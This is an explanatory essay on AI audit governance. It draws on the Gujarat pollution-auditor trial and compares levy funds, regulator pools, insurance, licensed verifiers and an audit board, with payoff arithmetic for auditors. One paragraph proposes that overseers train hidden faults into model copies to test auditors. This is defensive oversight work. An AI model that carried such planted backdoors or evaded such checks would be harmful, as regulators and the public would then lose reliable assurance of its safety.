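### What Gujarat kept

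Gujarat extended random assignment of auditors and fixed fees to the whole state in January 2015. According to J-PAL, software assigns the auditors, so officials can't steer a plant towards a lenient auditor. Plants now pay a fixed fee for the audit, whereas the researchers raised the money during the trial.

Gujarat did not adopt the whole package. 3ie helped fund the trial, and its *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that officials were still reviewing audit reports themselves instead of sending experts to repeat readings. Regulators in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, consulted on similar schemes but changed nothing. Neither 3ie nor J-PAL gives figures for the accuracy of audits under the statewide scheme. No second trial of the package seems to have appeared, so the strong results come from two years in one state.

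The blogger gulzar05 (2015) called the comparison a straw man, since anyone could have guessed that independent auditors would do better than auditors chosen by the plants. Some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small public works such as school buildings. The result was predictable in direction but not in size. Illinois has also chosen a system for AI close to the one gulzar05 thought too weak to be worth testing, in which companies choose their own auditors.

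### What carries over to AI developers

Some findings in an AI audit can be checked, as a chimney reading can. A second auditor can confirm that a developer ran a promised test, or run the same test on the same model. But nobody can measure the true chance that a model's safeguards will fail and cause a catastrophe. On that question, bonuses like those that rewarded honesty in Gujarat could encourage herding, because an auditor paid for matching a second auditor's opinion would do best by guessing what the other was going to say.

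Planting flaws could give an overseer known answers to check auditors against on some of the harder questions. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical contract in which an overseer secretly changes something and sees whether the auditor reports it. An overseer of AI audits could train a hidden fault into a copy of a model, or remove a required record from a developer's files. This would show which auditors were careless or unskilled, but only at finding the kinds of fault the overseer had thought of.

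Random assignment also needs enough qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, and they offered to do more work than the new system required. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised AI safety evaluators probably employed only a few hundred people in total, and these evaluators specialise in different risks. If only two organisations could assess biological risks, a developer would know it would be assigned one of them and could try to stay on good terms with both. Auditors also need time to learn a developer's systems, so reassigning them every year would waste much of the scarce expertise. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases.

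Honest reports changed behaviour in Gujarat because the regulator acted on violations. In the year before the trial, it had cut off utilities to about 10% of the plants. A large AI developer facing a maximum fine of $3 million in Illinois would have less to fear from an honest audit.

### A levy or a public pool

Several proposals would stop AI developers from paying auditors directly. The table shows who would choose the auditor and where the money would come from.

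| Model | Who chooses the auditor | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Industry levy | An independent fund | Developers, in proportion to their spending on AI |
| Regulator-run pool | The regulator | Fees or public money |
| Insurer-paid audits | The insurer | Developers, through their premiums |
| Competing licensed verifiers | Usually the developer, from a list of licensed bodies | The developer |

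Brundage and colleagues recommend none of these yet, because there is so little evidence on how they perform.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that each leading developer put 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, or about $10 million to $50 million per company at 2025 spending levels. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and rotate them. The fund would grow with the industry, and no assessor would lose income by displeasing one developer. Five companies would contribute $50 million to $250 million a year in total. By comparison, METR announced commitments of around $71 million in August 2026.

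But the developers would still supply all the money, and they could stop if contributions were voluntary. The fund would also be every assessor's main customer. If its managers favoured one method, assessors would have a reason to adopt it, so a scheme meant to protect independent judgment could make their judgments more alike. Koivula was a fellow at the Future of Life Institute and Tlaie at SaferAI, which does the kind of work such a fund might pay for.

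A pool run by a regulator would be closer to the Gujarat model. Unlike an industry fund, a regulator could compel developers to contribute and, if the law allowed it, to open their records. The main objection is that the pool's success would then depend on the regulator. A government that wants its companies to win a technological race may underfund the pool or choose undemanding auditors. Gujarat's reform, which took three years to go from official approval to practice, also shows that a regulator can support an idea and still leave out its most demanding part.

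### Insurers with their own money at risk

Another approach would require developers to insure themselves against the harm their models might cause. The insurer would then have a reason to pay for an honest audit, since underestimating the risk could cost it money. The Institute for Law & AI prefers this to letting developers hire their own verifiers. Another of its posts, by an author who works for an AI insurance start-up, compares such insurers to a fire insurer that covers a whole neighbourhood. Because it covers the house next door too, that insurer considers the danger that a fire will spread there, which a homeowner ignores.

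Some of the interest in insurance comes from people who would profit from it. Brundage and colleagues call insurers "natural principals for auditing services", and two of the paper's contributors work at the AI Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance. The company also helps fund AVERI, the nonprofit that led the paper, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

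The hardest problem is setting a price. If a policy pays out $1 billion in a catastrophe, the insurer needs about $10 million a year to break even when the yearly chance is one in 100, but only $1 million when it is one in 1,000. Ten years without a catastrophe would do little to show the insurer which chance is right, because that would happen 90% of the time at one in 100 and 99% of the time at one in 1,000. Even Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, which favours insurance, concedes that good risk models for the most advanced AI are missing.

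CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* attributes the retreat mainly to a lack of information, since insurers can't tell whether customers have the safeguards they claim. It notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify customers' security. Several insurers, including AIG, have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for AI mistakes, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Requiring developers to buy insurance would amount to a ban if no insurer would sell it to them.

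An insurer also cares only about losses it has to pay. Suppose a catastrophe would cause $100 billion in damage, the policy pays at most $1 billion, and a $10 million audit would cut the yearly chance of the catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. The audit would save society an expected $500 million a year but the insurer only $5 million, so the insurer would not buy it. Raising the limit would give the insurer more reason to buy audits, but cover would be harder to find. If the government promised to pay the largest losses, cover would be easier to find, but the insurer would still have little reason to pay for audits.

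Insurers might also make the same mistake as one another. With almost no claims to learn from, they would have to rely on theoretical models of how a catastrophe could happen, and few people can build those. If ten insurers bought the same model and it left out a danger, all ten would charge too little and none would order the audit that might reveal it. Insurance for AI catastrophes is too new for anyone to know whether this would happen, but the rating agencies' models of the housing market failed in much the same way.

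Other proposals share out the risk differently:

- Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory government scheme in which developers would pay a fee based on risk for each large training run. The fees would help fund risk modelling and safety research. The scheme would not need private insurers to offer cover, but one official estimate of risk would replace several competing ones.
- Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests making developers share liability for one another's catastrophes, which could lead them to insure one another and watch their rivals closely. Rivals understand the technology better than any insurer, though they may also share its blind spots.
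- AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers receive regular payments but can lose their money if a defined disaster occurs. The payments buyers demanded would give a public estimate of the risk, though perhaps one based on the same few models.

### Verifiers that compete for developers

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark) developed the idea behind many of the IVO bills. The government would set the level of safety it wants and license private regulators to achieve it, and each developer would have to buy oversight from one of them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would make the system voluntary. A developer that met a licensed body's standards and passed a yearly audit could not be sued for harm that users caused by misusing its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or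 grossly negligent. The government could revoke the licence of a body that ignored violations.

The strongest argument for these systems is that nobody yet knows the best way to assess advanced AI. Several bodies could try different methods, and the others would not have to repeat one body's mistake. Ball also expects competition to keep costs down and lead some bodies to specialize, for example in models anyone can download.

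Under Ball's plan, each body publishes its own technical standards, so developers could shop for an easy standard as well as an easy auditor. Ball, a fellow at the IVO advocate Fathom when the paper appeared, relies partly on the threat that a lenient body would lose its licence, but the government might not discover the leniency until after a disaster. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* criticises OpenAI's 2026 proposal for letting developers hire their own auditors without the independence rules that would bind licensed evaluators. It also says that the choice between a single verifier and a competitive market remains open.

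A government could license several verifiers and assign them to developers itself. This would preserve different methods and stop developers from shopping around. But verifiers would no longer win business by doing better work, so the government would need another way to reward good work. Bova and colleagues (2024) model this problem in *Both eyes open* and warn against paying auditors mainly for the violations they catch.

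Suppose a careful audit costs $1 million more than a careless one, and auditors are rewarded only for catching violations. A developer that knows its auditor is careful will behave safely, so the auditor catches nothing, earns no reward and loses the extra $1 million. Bova and colleagues propose paying every auditor unless the government finds a violation that the auditor missed. If the payment is $3 million, a careful auditor keeps $2 million after the extra cost. If a careless auditor's client behaves unsafely and the government discovers this half the time, the careless auditor earns $1.5 million on average, less than the careful one. If the government discovers only one violation in five, the careless auditor earns $2.4 million on average, more than the careful one. The scheme therefore works only if the government can find violations that auditors miss, and find them often enough.

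### An auditor of auditors

Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company and overlooked signs of fraud before it collapsed. In 2002 the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit that decides who may audit listed companies, inspects and investigates auditors, and can fine them. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former SEC chairmen supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it.

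The United States thus adopted something like Gujarat's checks, but without random assignment or central payment. Duflo and colleagues expected checks alone to be weak. Even taking the PCAOB into account, they knew of no reform anywhere, as of 2013, that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives. To show whether PCAOB inspections improved audits, researchers would have to compare similar auditors who did and did not face them.

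Brundage and colleagues want a similar nonprofit for AI, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* also proposes a standing board, mainly to keep audits up to date as the technology changes. Such a body could provide the independent checks that both the Gujarat package and Bova and colleagues' payment rule require by repeating some of the auditors' tests, planting flaws for auditors to find and ordering second opinions.

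The board would have fewer failures to learn from than the PCAOB. Companies regularly go bankrupt or correct their accounts, which shows inspectors where an auditor may have missed something, while AI catastrophes should be too rare to teach the board much. If it compensated by prescribing detailed tests, every auditor would run the same ones and miss the same dangers. It could instead let auditors choose their methods and judge them on whether they found deliberately planted flaws. Either way, it would have to recruit from the same few hundred specialists as the auditors, leaving fewer people to do the audits.
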